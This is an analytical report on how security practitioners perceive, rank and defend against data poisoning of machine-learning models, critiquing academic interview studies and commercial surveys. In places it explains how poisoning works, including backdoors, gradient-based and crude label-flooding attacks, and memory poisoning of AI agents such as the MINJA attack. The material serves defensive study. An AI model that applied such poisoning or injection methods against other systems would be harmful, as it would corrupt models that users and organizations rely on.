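Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which suits very small samples. The test calculates how probable each possible table of answers would be if background made no difference. The p-value is the combined probability of the observed table and every table that is no more probable. The published figures, however, are meant to be the probability of the observed table alone, which is almost always smaller than the p-value and can make an ordinary result look remarkable. At least one figure is also miscalculated, since the formula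 given for privacy education comes to about 0.18, not 0.001.

| Background | Published figure | Full test on the published table |
|---|---|---|
| Experience in cybersecurity | 0.017 | 0.80 |
| Education in cybersecurity | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Education in privacy | 0.001 | 0.73 |

None of the three p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The lowest is for a comparison in which participants with an education in cybersecurity were less concerned than the others. Only one of those seven participants called security extremely relevant to machine learning, compared with three of the five without such an education. The evidence for a link between knowledge and concern therefore comes from the larger survey, which has its own problems.

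The academic half of the comparison involved 15 students, who tried two security puzzles and answered questions about them. In the second puzzle, they had to make a bakery chatbot mistake one cookie for another product by poisoning its training data. None succeeded in the 15 minutes allowed. The exercise tested a teaching method, and the students didn't rank any attacks.

### Other academic evidence from 2025 and 2026

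The remaining recent studies don't rate poisoning separately, but they help show what practitioners encounter and what experts want done. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric, 2026) collected 14 survey responses, eight from people in finance and most from security staff. Five of the 14 (35.7%) said they had directly encountered attacks such as evasion or poisoning, compared with the five of 139 who described an attack on a model to Grosse and colleagues.

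This doesn't show a tenfold increase, because the researchers asked about evasion and poisoning together, and all five respondents might have met only evasion. "Encountered" is also a broad term for people whose job is to follow what attackers do, and several respondents may have worked at the same institution and had the same incident in mind. In the accompanying interviews, from early 2025, the only clear statement about poisoning came from the leader of a cyber defence team, who said the team wouldn't rely on AI for high-stakes monitoring without safeguards against poisoning and manipulation of models.

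Developers' problem reports are closer to an unprompted measure. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) sorts security issues that developers of AI projects reported, counting 63 with model inputs and prompts, 48 with exposed data and 29 with data integrity, which includes poisoning. In one of the 29, developers of the Open-Assistant chatbot noted that someone running their software on an untrusted machine might tamper with the data. These counts probably understate poisoning, because developers can report only what they notice, and a malicious prompt is much easier to notice than a poisoned record. The counts still suggest that poisoning gets less of developers' attention than its place in the rankings implies.

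Experts on the most advanced AI systems seem to have other priorities. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored 68 possible projects for their importance to AI security. The appendix lists 20 high-scoring projects, and none is specifically about poisoned training data. The project that scored highest for importance was a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, and two more of the top ten would protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, from theft. However, the experts scored projects, not attacks, and the 48 projects left out of the appendix may include one on poisoning. The theft they had in mind, a foreign intelligence service breaking in and taking the weights, also differs from the model stealing that Grosse and colleagues asked about,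 which works through queries.

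## What do practitioners understand by poisoning, and do they defend against it?

Practitioners who tick "poisoning" in a survey can mean different things. Some picture users uploading bad data, while others picture a break-in or malicious software. Interview studies are a better guide to what practitioners mean than questionnaires, because interviewers can ask them to explain. Few interviewees had defended a model against poisoning or any similar attack, although many had ordinary safeguards that make poisoning harder.

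### How start-up staff pictured an attack

*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Two multinationals refused to take part after assessing the risk. More than half of the participants were managers, and most had PhDs. The researchers date the interviews to 2019 but also say COVID-19 forced them to work remotely, so 2020 is more likely.

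Participants drew the stages of one of their machine-learning projects on a shared digital whiteboard, from collecting data to using the model, and then discussed where someone could attack it. At the end, the interviewers showed them examples of attacks, such as evasion and backdoors, and asked how each would work against their system. One participant, at a business-intelligence firm, had already marked several threats by then. Another, in healthcare, had marked none and had only added a star to show the most important component. Five of the 15 didn't mention attacks on models until the interviewers asked.

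When the business-intelligence participant saw the example of a backdoor, he said "the only way to install a backdoor into our models" would be through malicious Python modules, and drew an arrow to them. He was thinking of an ordinary software backdoor, whereas the interviewers meant a behaviour that a model learns from tampered data. A participant in retail said a poisoner "would have to get through the Google cloud infrastructure". A participant at a different business-intelligence company came closer to the textbook idea of poisoning. He thought it was possible and said staff would have to check the data by hand, because the company didn't "blindly trust feedback from the user".

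Bieringer and colleagues take the participant's remark about Google's cloud as a sign that people confuse attacks on models with ordinary security, since a poisoner can send bad data through the normal upload route. A poisoner can do this if the system learns from uploads, but if it learns only from records stored in the cloud, an attacker would have to break in, and the participant was right. Many participants described whole systems in which the model was one of several parts, so it was natural for them to think about how an attacker would get in.

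The team also counted which topics came up together. Model stealing often came up with ordinary theft of code, but poisoning didn't regularly come up with any other topic. So the confusion about poisoning appears in individual answers rather than as a pattern across the group, and 15 interviews are too few to say how common it is.

The retail participant was also the only one who reported completing lectures on attacks on models. Someone at a computer-vision company who reported no such training correctly explained how a customer could copy the company's model by submitting 100,000 images. Self-reported training is therefore an unreliable measure of knowledge, which is another reason to be careful with the comparison between course-takers and others in the 139-person survey.

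### What teams knew and what they had in place

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, asked a larger group similar questions in an online questionnaire. Between July and October 2020, 1,471 people clicked on the link and 94 finished. Removing the students left 83 practitioners, most in Europe and about two-thirds at companies with more than 200 employees. The team said in the introduction that the survey was about security and privacy and offered no payment, so those who finished were probably more interested in the subject than most.

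Of the 83 respondents, 65% called securing their models important or very important, but 24% had never heard of any of the four attacks the questionnaire described, including poisoning. Familiarity didn't differ significantly between the four attacks. This is weak evidence against the idea that poisoning tops the rankings because Tay made it famous, because a sample of 83 would reveal only a large difference.

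People who considered security important didn't know noticeably more about it. The team calculated an awareness score from the answers about attacks and defences, and its correlation with perceived importance was only 0.07. They conclude that awareness was low, partly because the median score was 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 24% is better evidence of low awareness than the median. The scale runs from the least aware person in the survey to the most aware, so the median can't show whether the group as a whole knew little.

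The answers about defences are more encouraging. The most widely used measures included access control, data sanitization (removing faulty or suspicious records) and data provenance (recording where data came from). Up to half of the respondents had implemented such measures. All three can help against poisoning, but companies have other reasons to use them, such as privacy law and the need for accurate data.

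By contrast, only 10% to 20% of respondents had "implemented" anything for each of the four attacks. The questionnaire asked about preventive measures, but Boenisch and colleagues discuss the figure as the share who had carried out an attack themselves, perhaps as a test. If the figure does refer to prevention, many respondents had measures that would hinder a poisoner but didn't think of them as a defence against poisoning.

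These answers are now six years old, but *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still cites the study as evidence that practitioners' awareness is generally low.

### Why specific defences were rare

In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) investigated why companies weren't defending their models. They used the freelancing site Upwork to recruit 21 people who built models or prepared data for them, and paid each $89 for a 90-minute interview. They didn't mention security when recruiting, so their group should have been less self-selected than the questionnaire's. However, people who take freelance work may have less contact with a company's security staff than permanent employees do.

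Nearly half of the participants didn't know about attacks on models, and only one had implemented any defence against them. Few had come across the subject at university, and none in company training, which covered things like passwords and phishing. Several had heard of it only by chance, for instance on a podcast. Academic papers were little help, and one participant guessed that only one in ten practitioners could read them.

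Participants were also rarely asked to learn about such attacks. Clients and managers set project requirements, and participants doubted that those people knew about the attacks. Only one participant, who worked for a defence contractor, recalled a project with such a requirement. He said his team saw attacks on models "all the time", but that the subject "sounds like a boogeyman to a lot of engineers".

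Most participants also had no way to find out whether their own models were vulnerable. They tested for accuracy, and some tried unusual inputs. One offered colleagues a treat if they could break his model. That is a good way to find ordinary mistakes, but it would be unlikely to expose a backdoor, because a colleague would have to happen to use the trigger. Only one participant had tested a model against deliberate attacks before release, and none monitored models for attacks afterwards.

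Even people who had heard of the attacks sometimes misjudged them. An attacker can create adversarial examples just by querying a model, but one person whose company let customers query its models thought the attack would be possible only if someone got deep into the company's own systems.

The division of work within companies makes it particularly hard to defend against poisoning, because an attacker corrupts data where it is collected and the damage appears where the model is used. People working at one stage often knew little about the other. "We just get it from [the client] and then we train," said one data scientist. A data engineer said that his team didn't know much about the models others would build with its data. Several participants considered their data safe because it was internal, although they didn't know whether anyone had protected it. When asked who was responsible for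 defending the model, they named the security team, the web developers or the owner of the company.

Similar complaints appear in more recent interviews with permanent staff, many of them at much larger companies. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, spoke to 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose organizations already used AI in their main business. Ten described poor communication between departments, ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and eight said tools for assessing AI systems were lacking. The interviews show that these organizational problems have persisted, but not how companies handle poisoning, because they covered trustworthy AI in general and included no machine-learning engineers.

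### Security teams that use language models

The closest recent evidence on poisoning comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organization's networks for attacks and respond to them. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 members of such teams at 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026. All had experience with large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

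The researchers asked participants to rate five risks of using these models, including made-up answers and data leaks. They left out poisoning and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text that a model reads, because they wanted to ask about consequences rather than attack methods. Many participants brought up such attacks unprompted and expressed strong concern. This concern seems much more common than among the 139 practitioners, who mentioned poisoning only seven times.

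But it is hard to tell how much of the concern was about poisoning. Thurner and colleagues do not report a separate count for each attack, and the examples they quote are mostly about prompt injection and about models with access to too much information. Also, the participants were security professionals, whose job is to think about attackers, whereas most of the people in the older studies built models. The difference could therefore be due to occupation rather than a change over time.

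Most of these teams used models that other companies had trained, which limited what they could do about training data. One engineer said bias in a model was "really not up to us", because the provider chose the training data. The same would apply to poisoning. Participants could, however, control the model's input, and almost all of them suggested retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the input. They hoped that it would reduce made-up answers, though only one reported using it.

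### A wider meaning of "poisoning"

Researchers now apply the word "poisoning" to those retrieved documents too. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists several points at which an attacker can poison a language-model system. Besides stages of training, they are the addition of documents to a retrieval collection, updates to the model's stored memory, and the descriptions of the tools it can use. Yet it defines poisoning as altering data or feedback so that the model *learns* what the attacker wants. A model that repeats a false document it retrieved hasn't learned anything, and will stop repeating it once someone deletes the document.

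An AI agent's memory can be poisoned in a similar way. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with some independence, and it may save notes about past work to consult later. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes an attack called MINJA, in which the attacker only sends the agent ordinary-looking queries. These lead the agent to save misleading records of its reasoning, which it retrieves when another user asks a related question. The attack succeeded 76.8% of the time on average, without any change to the model or its training data.

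Organizations that advise practitioners also use the term this way. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) notes that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of security risks, includes memory poisoning in its list for AI agents. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of memory poisoning, cites a February 2026 post by Microsoft's security researchers on "AI recommendation poisoning", which also concerns memory.

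The meaning of "poisoning" has clearly widened in research and security guidance, but it is less certain that ordinary practitioners now use the term more broadly. Thurner and colleagues don't report what their participants meant by it, and the studies by Bieringer, Boenisch and Mink appeared before most companies used language models.

The difference affects how to read recent surveys. A company that buys a chatbot and connects it to an internal wiki trains nothing, so it can do little about poisoned training data except choose its supplier carefully. But if "poisoning" includes false documents, any employee who can edit the wiki is a possible attacker, and the company can respond by restricting who edits it. Two managers at this company could give poisoning opposite ratings and both be right, because they are using different definitions. If a survey also lists prompt injection separately,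 respondents could count a document with hidden instructions as either.

### Does concern lead to action?

The table lists what practitioners in the three older studies said they did. The last column is a judgement about how each measure would affect poisoning of training data.

| Measure | Who reported it | Effect on poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| General measures such as access control, data sanitization and provenance records | Up to half of the 83 respondents (Boenisch and colleagues) | Can keep bad data out or help to trace it |
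| People checking the system's work | 3 of 15 for reasons other than security; 2 more knew it made attacks harder (Bieringer and colleagues) | Useful if they check the training data |
| Retraining the model | 4 of 15, two of them as a defence (Bieringer and colleagues) | Harmful if the new data is poisoned |
| Comparing current data with last month's | At least 1 of 21 (Mink and colleagues) | May reveal a large or crude attempt |
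| Testing a model against attacks before release | 1 of 21 (Mink and colleagues) | Depends on the attacks tested |
| Monitoring a model for attacks | None of 21 (Mink and colleagues) | – |

Most of this activity had other purposes. One participant in the start-up interviews sent examples the model was unsure about back into the training set to improve the next version. Bieringer and colleagues count retraining as a defence because it can make some attacks harder, but it can also make poisoning easier, as it did with Tay.

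Poisoning's place in the rankings therefore doesn't mean that companies were working to prevent it. The rankings and the interviews mostly involve different people, so comparing them can't establish whether those who ranked poisoning first did anything about it. But if concern about poisoning had been driving spending across industry, these interviews should have contained some sign of it, and they contain very little.

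How likely people think an attack is may better predict whether they act. In the 139-person survey, Grosse and colleagues found that the number of defences an organization had depended on its exposure to threats or on how likely it thought it was to be targeted. This fits the Microsoft interviews, where poisoning ranked first on impact but few organizations would assign staff to it.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners put prompt injection first in OWASP's August 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, although it wouldn't have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight it so hard that few successful attacks become public. That explanation is much less convincing for poisoning, because the interviews show so little effort to prevent it. Ordinary access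 controls may be stopping some poisoning attempts, and others may go unnoticed because nobody is looking for them.

### The case for doing little

Some of the reasons practitioners gave for their inaction are good. Seven of the 15 start-up participants doubted that a real attacker would have the motive or the ability. One who worked on medical software couldn't see what anyone would gain by fooling the model. A respondent in the Boenisch study wrote "I never thought about securing my machine learning systems", which became the paper's title, and explained that these systems were mainly for research rather than production. That is a good reason, because an attack on a model that nobody relies on does little harm.

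Defences can also cost more than they save. The defence contractor's employee told Mink and colleagues that a company would need three or four specialists, costing "millions of dollars a year". A firm with a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million to poisoning this year has an expected loss of $1,000, which is less than such a team costs per day. Some defences also make a model less accurate. A participant who worked on financial models said that his client, a bank, would not accept this because errors cost it money. Another participant thought that customers would accept it if the project would otherwise collapse.

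It is also unclear what a company should buy. Mink and colleagues explain that attackers have got around many published defences by adapting to them, and that defences with mathematical guarantees often reduce accuracy or add complexity. None of their participants knew of a ready-made tool. The researchers advise companies to learn about the risks, assign responsibility and prepare to respond if necessary, but they don't recommend particular defences.

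Participants' other reasons for not worrying about poisoning are weaker. Nine of the 15 start-up participants believed they already had techniques that worked as defences. Passwords and encryption protect a closed archive, but they don't stop bad data from a customer who is allowed to submit it. Some participants were unconcerned because they hadn't seen an attack, which is weak evidence if a company doesn't monitor for attacks.

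The argument for doing little also depends on someone having checked where the training data comes from, and many of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed couldn't have said. The computer-vision participant in the start-up study said poisoning was "not really a concern" because the company hadn't observed much of it. But the company let the public upload images, so whether it needed a defence depended largely on whether those images went into the training set, which it could have found out with almost no effort.

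## What do the commercial security surveys of 2025 and 2026 report?

Security companies and consulting firms survey far more people than academic researchers do, and they mostly ask security managers rather than the people who build models. One of these surveys found a 26% victim rate for poisoning, the highest so far. In another, poisoning ranked low because respondents could also choose data leaks and misuse of AI tools.

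The 26% comes from IO (formerly ISMS.online), which sells software for complying with security standards. Muncaster (2025) presents the results on the company's behalf in *The state of information security report 2025*. Darktrace, which sells security tools that use AI, covers worries about AI in *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The PwC figures mentioned earlier come from *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026). PwC's *Irish firms weigh up risks posed by AI* (2026) gives a related result from the previous edition.

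| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result for poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IO | 3,001 security managers, 2,000 in the UK and 1,001 in the US, 23 July to 7 August 2025 | Security incidents the business experienced in the last 12 months | 26% |
| Darktrace | More than 1,500 security leaders in 14 countries, published 2026 | Top concerns about using AI, with eight options | 34% for all "model integrity risks", sixth place |
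| PwC, 2027 edition | Security and risk leaders among 3,934 executives in 71 countries, May to July 2026 | AI-enabled attacks the organization is least prepared to address, top five | 52%, level with adversarial attacks and one point behind botnets |
| PwC, 2026 edition | Nearly 4,000 executives in 72 countries | AI attack scenarios of most concern for the next 12 months | Not in the top three |

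### IO's figure of one in four

IO asked respondents which types of security incident their business had "experienced in the last 12 months" and let them choose several. The table shows the results Muncaster reports, with the 2024 figures where IO published them.

| Incident | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Data breach | 31% | 21% |
| Phishing | 30% | 12% |
| Malware infection | 29% | – |
| Cloud breach | 27% | 10% |
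| AI data poisoning | 26% | – |
| Network intrusion | 24% | 16% |
| Social engineering | 21% | – |
| Deepfakes or cloning | 20% | 33% |
| Authentication breach | 20% | 2% |
| Ransomware | 19% | 29% |
| Breach of mobile or connected devices | 19% | 10% |
| Supply chain compromise | 15% | 7% |

It is hard to know what the roughly 780 people who chose poisoning had in mind. In its press release, IO (2025) explains that in data poisoning "hackers corrupt the data that trains AI systems". But neither the release nor the report indicates that Censuswide, the polling firm, gave respondents this definition or asked them to describe what had happened, and neither document describes an incident. Sampling error is a smaller concern, because a random sample of 3,001 would have a margin of error of only about 1.6 percentage points.

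Without a definition, a respondent could reasonably select "poisoning" on a survey after a failed attempt, an attack on a supplier's model or the discovery of a false document in a chatbot's search collection. Others may have counted bad data that nobody had planted. Respondents' descriptions of incidents matter because only five of the 24 practitioners who reported a circumvention to Grosse and colleagues described an attack on a model.

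The order of the incidents is also surprising. Phishing leads poisoning by just four points, even though an attacker needs only an email address to try phishing but has to influence a model's training data to poison it. Poisoning is also well ahead of ransomware, which is hard for victims to miss. Nearly every company receives phishing emails, so respondents may have counted only phishing that succeeded. If they applied the same standard to poisoning, a quarter of these businesses had a model corrupted within a year and knew about it.

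Muncaster attributes the figure to companies building their own systems on large language models. IO's evidence for this is weak. It found that 79% of respondents had adopted new technologies "such as" AI, machine learning or blockchain, which would include a company that had bought a chatbot but never trained a model. If only these adopters could have suffered poisoning, about a third of them suffered it.

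Some other answers from the same respondents are hard to believe. According to Muncaster, 71% said that their business had been fined in the past 12 months for a data breach or for violating data protection rules, and 11% put the total above £500,000. If that were typical, such fines would be routine for British and American companies. The 2024 result is even stranger, because nobody reported avoiding a fine, though perhaps that year's questionnaire didn't offer that answer. Anyone who guessed about fines, which leave paperwork, could easily have guessed about poisoning too, which may leave no trace.

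Comparisons with 2024 need similar caution. Reported authentication breaches rose tenfold in a year, probably more because of the sample or the questionnaire than because of attackers. Muncaster says that the 2024 survey included Australia, whereas IO's press release describes a 2024 sample of 1,020 people in the UK and US. Since IO gives no 2024 figure for poisoning, the survey can't show whether poisoning is increasing.

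IO also asked how prepared organizations were to detect, defend against and recover from different threats. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* reports that 86% felt prepared for data poisoning. At least 12% of respondents must therefore have both reported an incident and felt prepared, which is nearly half of those who reported an incident. A company that had caught an attack and retrained its model might well feel confident, but few of the practitioners in the interview studies could have detected such an attack. Mascellino (2026), in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*, gives another reason for doubt. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage information systems, found that 71% of organizations had never held an AI incident response exercise.

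There are also good reasons to expect IO's figure to be higher than the 1.4% victim rate among Grosse and colleagues' 139 practitioners. IO asked about incidents anywhere in the business, while Grosse and colleagues asked about the respondent's own AI systems and collected details of only the most severe case. Companies have adopted far more AI since the earlier survey, and people now use "poisoning" more broadly. But these differences would have to explain a rate 18 times as high. The safest reading is that about a quarter of IO's respondents believe their company experienced something they would call data poisoning.

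The published headlines present respondents' reports as established attacks. IO announced that one in four organizations "fall victim" to poisoning, and Infosecurity Magazine's headline did much the same. The magazine noted that people had previously thought of poisoning as more theoretical than widespread. Such a large change, to a quarter of companies being hit, would have been a good reason to ask IO for examples.

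### Poisoning beside data leaks and misuse

Darktrace's survey allows a broader comparison of concerns about AI use. Respondents most often chose exposure of sensitive data (61%), followed by possible violations of data security and privacy (56%), misuse of AI tools (51%), software vulnerabilities in those tools (49%) and unauthorized access to them (39%). Fewer (34%) chose "model integrity risks", for which the examples were poisoning and adversarial attacks. Only supply chain risks in AI components (23%) and shadow AI, the use of AI tools without permission (19%), ranked lower.

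At most 34% of respondents chose this option because of poisoning, since some presumably chose it for adversarial attacks alone. The eight percentages add up to 332, so respondents chose three or four concerns on average, and the average option drew about 42%. Even together, poisoning and adversarial attacks drew fewer respondents than the average option.

The exact rank of model integrity is less informative, because the options overlap. The top two both concern the security of private data, and if Darktrace had combined them, model integrity would have ranked fifth of seven. Someone worried about downloading a model with a backdoor could also have chosen supply chain risks. But no reasonable regrouping would bring poisoning close to exposure of sensitive data in the ranking.

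This result is compatible with the academic rankings. The Microsoft interviews and the 2022 questionnaire compared poisoning with other attacks on models, such as model stealing. Darktrace's list has one option for attacks that corrupt a model's behaviour and none for stealing the model, so poisoning could still be the attack on models that worries people most. The 139 practitioners also mentioned data issues, such as leaks, far more often than poisoning when they answered without a list. Respondents in both surveys seem to worry more about leaks from their systems than about what someone might put into them.

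IO's and Darktrace's figures are harder to reconcile. IO's victim rate is about three-quarters of the share of Darktrace's respondents who were concerned about model integrity at all. One would expect a bigger difference, because people usually worry about many more kinds of incident than they have experienced. The samples differ, and a company that has dealt with an attack may stop considering it a top concern. Still, if a quarter of companies had suffered poisoning in a year, it would be odd for so few security leaders to list it as a concern.

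Darktrace asked about AI agents in a separate question, so how they rank against poisoning is unknown. It reports that 92% of respondents were concerned about how agents affect security. Its charts appear to show that only 77% were at least moderately concerned, so the 92% must include people with milder concerns. About 45% were extremely or very concerned about agents, 44% about outside tools such as ChatGPT, and 34% about models their organization had built or customized.

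Those in-house models are the ones whose training data a company is most likely to control, and they drew the least concern in all five industries that Darktrace lists. Many respondents may have had no such models. It would be sensible for them not to worry about poisoning of their own training data, though a supplier's model could still be poisoned.

More of Darktrace's respondents had monitoring in place than listed model integrity as a top concern. Forty-two percent said they had introduced "model monitoring or drift detection" for generative AI, which means watching for changes in a model's inputs or performance. None of the 21 people whom Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored models for attacks. The difference may reflect progress since 2023, but the survey option also covers monitoring for ordinary faults, and Darktrace's respondents answered for whole organizations.

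IO also asked about worries for the coming year. AI-generated misinformation came first at 42%, followed by AI-assisted phishing at 38% and shadow AI at 34%. Poisoning wasn't among these top three, although IO's chief executive places it "high on the list of emerging concerns" in the report's foreword.

### What PwC's respondents felt unprepared for

PwC's 52% for poisoning is the highest recent figure, but PwC asked security and risk leaders to rank the AI-enabled attacks their organization was least prepared to address, not the ones they feared most. A company that faces a serious threat of poisoning and has neglected it would give the same answer as one that trains no models and has sensibly spent its money elsewhere.

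The ranking is also relative. Because the percentages count top-five places, as Markovic explains, even a company with excellent defences against every attack on the list would have five for which it was least prepared. PwC's result therefore doesn't conflict with the 86% of IO's respondents who felt prepared for poisoning, since IO asked them to rate their preparedness for each threat separately.

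How much poisoning's 52% stands out also depends on how many attacks were on the list. On its Irish website, PwC (2026) gives 47% for the next attack, malware that adapts to avoid detection. If every respondent filled all five places, the percentages for the whole list would add up to 500. If only three attacks scored above 47%, reaching that total would take at least eleven options. With eleven, the average would be about 45%, only a little below poisoning's 52%. With a longer list, the average would be lower and 52% would stand out more.

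The one-point lead of AI-directed botnets (networks of hijacked computers) is too small to mean much. PwC's summary doesn't give the number of people who answered this question. The previous edition had 1,740 respondents, all security leaders, and with that many, random variation could move a result by more than two points. PwC's results therefore support grouping the top three attacks together, but not ranking them within that group.

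The "AI-enabled" category may have confused respondents because it combines attacks that use AI, such as botnets and adaptive malware, with attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning and adversarial examples, which needn't use AI. A respondent who read "AI-enabled" literally might have pictured an attacker using AI to produce large amounts of false data. That would concern a company that collects text from the web, but not one that trains only on its own sales records.

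The previous edition of PwC's survey asked about concern rather than preparedness, and the top three scenarios were AI-powered malware (62%), AI-powered supply chain attacks (56%) and social engineering with deepfakes (48%). Poisoning either ranked lower or was not an option. It may therefore have entered the top three a year later because the question changed rather than because respondents had become more worried about it.

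PwC's claim that protecting AI systems "has become" the biggest gap in preparedness has a similar weakness. In the 2027 edition, half of security leaders put attacks on AI systems in their top five threats, ahead of cloud-related threats at 40%. PwC's *New world, new rules*, the 2026 edition, listed twelve threats, but none was an attack on AI systems, so respondents couldn't have chosen it. That edition also counted the top three threats rather than the top five, which tends to lower every percentage. Cloud-related threats rose from 33% to 40% between the editions, and the two extra places could account for the whole rise.

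In the 2026 edition, only 41% of the leaders surveyed said their organization had put data quality capabilities in place everywhere, and another 37% said it had them in some parts. PwC was asking about data risk in general, but an organization that can't check the quality of its data will struggle to notice tampering. These figures are a better reason to worry about preparedness for poisoning than poisoning's position in a top five.

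News coverage and PwC's own Irish website both overstated PwC's results. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds*, says that 52% called adversarial AI attacks their biggest gap in preparedness, but those respondents had only placed the attacks among their top five. PwC's Irish website states that 50% of respondents "cite AI-system attacks as the top security threat". That 50% were security leaders who put these attacks among the five threats they were least prepared for. The Microsoft interviews were also reported as a more general finding than they supported, but this time the sponsor's own office made the mistake, and did so within three weeks.

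### Who answers and who pays

The respondents to these surveys differ from those in most of the academic studies. IO's press release describes its respondents as security managers, but its report says only that they work in information security. Darktrace calls its respondents security leaders, but a description on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says they also included administrators and practitioners. PwC surveyed senior executives, 36% of them from companies with revenues of at least $5 billion. By contrast, the 139 practitioners were mainly engineers, researchers and data scientists.

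A security manager is more likely than a data scientist to hear about incidents across a company, and should be better at comparing poisoning with ransomware or phishing. But the manager may not know which models the company trains or where the data comes from. Mink and colleagues found that even people who built models often didn't know how anyone had protected their data. IO's question about incidents required this kind of knowledge. Darktrace's question about concerns required much less, so security managers' answers are more credible on concerns than on incidents.

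PwC's results show that rankings within one survey can vary with respondents' job titles. Quantum computers, which may one day break common forms of encryption, ranked seventh among the threats that organizations felt least prepared for, but chief information security officers ranked them fourth. PwC suggests that the people closest to security see a more urgent need to prepare. Poisoning's rank could also rise or fall depending on how many chief executives, security officers and model builders are in the sample.

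All three sponsors also sell help with the problems their surveys ask about. IO sells software that supports compliance with ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, and its chief executive recommends the standard in the press release about poisoning. Darktrace invites readers to "Secure your AI with Darktrace" after its charts. PwC offers consulting and managed security services, and concludes in its summary that such services "have become essential".

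Commercial interests are more likely to influence which questions the sponsors ask and which results they promote than to make them invent or distort answers. IO led its press release with poisoning even though data breaches, phishing, malware and cloud breaches were all more common in its list. Poisoning was newer and so made a better headline. Darktrace had some reason to emphasize attacks on models, yet published a chart with them in sixth place. That makes its ranking a little more persuasive, although concern about data leaks and misuse of AI tools is also good for its business.

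The academic evidence also involves commercial interests, since Microsoft sells security products and its staff conducted the 2020 interviews. But that team published all eleven attacks and how many times each was picked, so readers can judge the result. Darktrace likewise gives all eight percentages, and PwC's 2026 edition prints the question and the number of respondents under its charts. IO prints its question, but its most striking figure depends on what respondents thought poisoning meant.

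Other industry publications add little about how organizations rank poisoning. Salesforce's *4th Edition State of IT*, a survey of more than 2,000 security, privacy and compliance leaders, mentions data poisoning when introducing its finding that 75% of organizations plan to increase their security budgets, but that figure doesn't show how much of the money will go towards protecting training data. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) introduces the dangers of AI as data leaks, cyberattacks and online harms, which are too broad to show where poisoning ranks.

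## Do real attackers use the techniques in academic papers?

Attackers mostly don't appear to use the techniques in academic papers. In documented cases, they have got past machine-learning systems with simple tricks, such as blurring a logo or submitting thousands of false reports. But the best evidence for this concerns evasion, and only a handful of poisoning cases are public. Subtle poisoning is also hard to notice, so the shortage of cases could mean that such attacks are rare or that victims miss them.

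### Calculated and crude poisoning

In many academic poisoning attacks, the attacker starts with a copy or rough imitation of the victim's model and calculates how small changes to each training example would alter the trained model's mistakes. This gives a gradient, the direction of change that helps the attacker most. Software nudges the examples in that direction and repeats the process many times. The attacker is looking for the set of poisoned examples P that maximizes H(θ(P)), where θ(P) is the model trained on P together with the clean data, and H measures how useful that model is to the attacker. Testing each P properly would take a full training run, so researchers use approximations.

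The crude alternative is to submit many false labels or reports and hope they shift the model. Suppose a very simple spam filter gives each message a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and sets its cut-off halfway between the average score of legitimate mail and the average score of spam. It has learned from 100 legitimate messages averaging 20 and 100 spam messages averaging 80, so the cut-off is 50. A spammer whose messages score 60 needs to push the cut-off above 60. That would take 51 false "not spam" reports on typical spam, which scores 80. A spammer who had worked out how the filter sets its cut-off would report only messages that score 100, and would need 34 reports.

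The calculation saves a third of the false reports, but at one cent each, that is only 17 cents. With a training set 10,000 times as large, the saving would be about $1,700, which might still not cover the cost of finding out how the filter works. Calculation is more useful to an attacker who can alter only a few examples or needs to stay hidden. Academic papers also describe simple attacks, such as the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, which needed little more than a list of words.

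### How phishers and spammers get past models

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) presents the main evidence that attackers prefer simple methods. The team included researchers from Meta and Norton, so they could describe systems that outsiders rarely see. Co-author Hyrum Anderson had already argued in his 2021 talk that academic research was a poor match for what businesses needed.

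They began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. A search for "evasion" found 2 reports, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" found 6. This is weak evidence, because a journalist writing about a fooled camera might use neither phrase.

Their study of a commercial phishing detector is more informative. The detector compares screenshots of web pages with the logos and login forms of well-known companies. In July 2022, it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain, so a human analyst had to review them. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The pages they discarded had confused the detector for other reasons, such as a logo missing from its training data.

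The attackers used simple tricks on the 100 pages, sometimes several on the same page. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the company's name on 16. Phishers have used similar methods against text-recognition software for decades, and none of them requires any knowledge of the model.

Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't prove how anyone made these pages. An attacker could have blurred a logo by guesswork or by calculation, and the researchers would have to ask the attacker to be certain. They think guesswork is much more likely because it takes less effort and it works.

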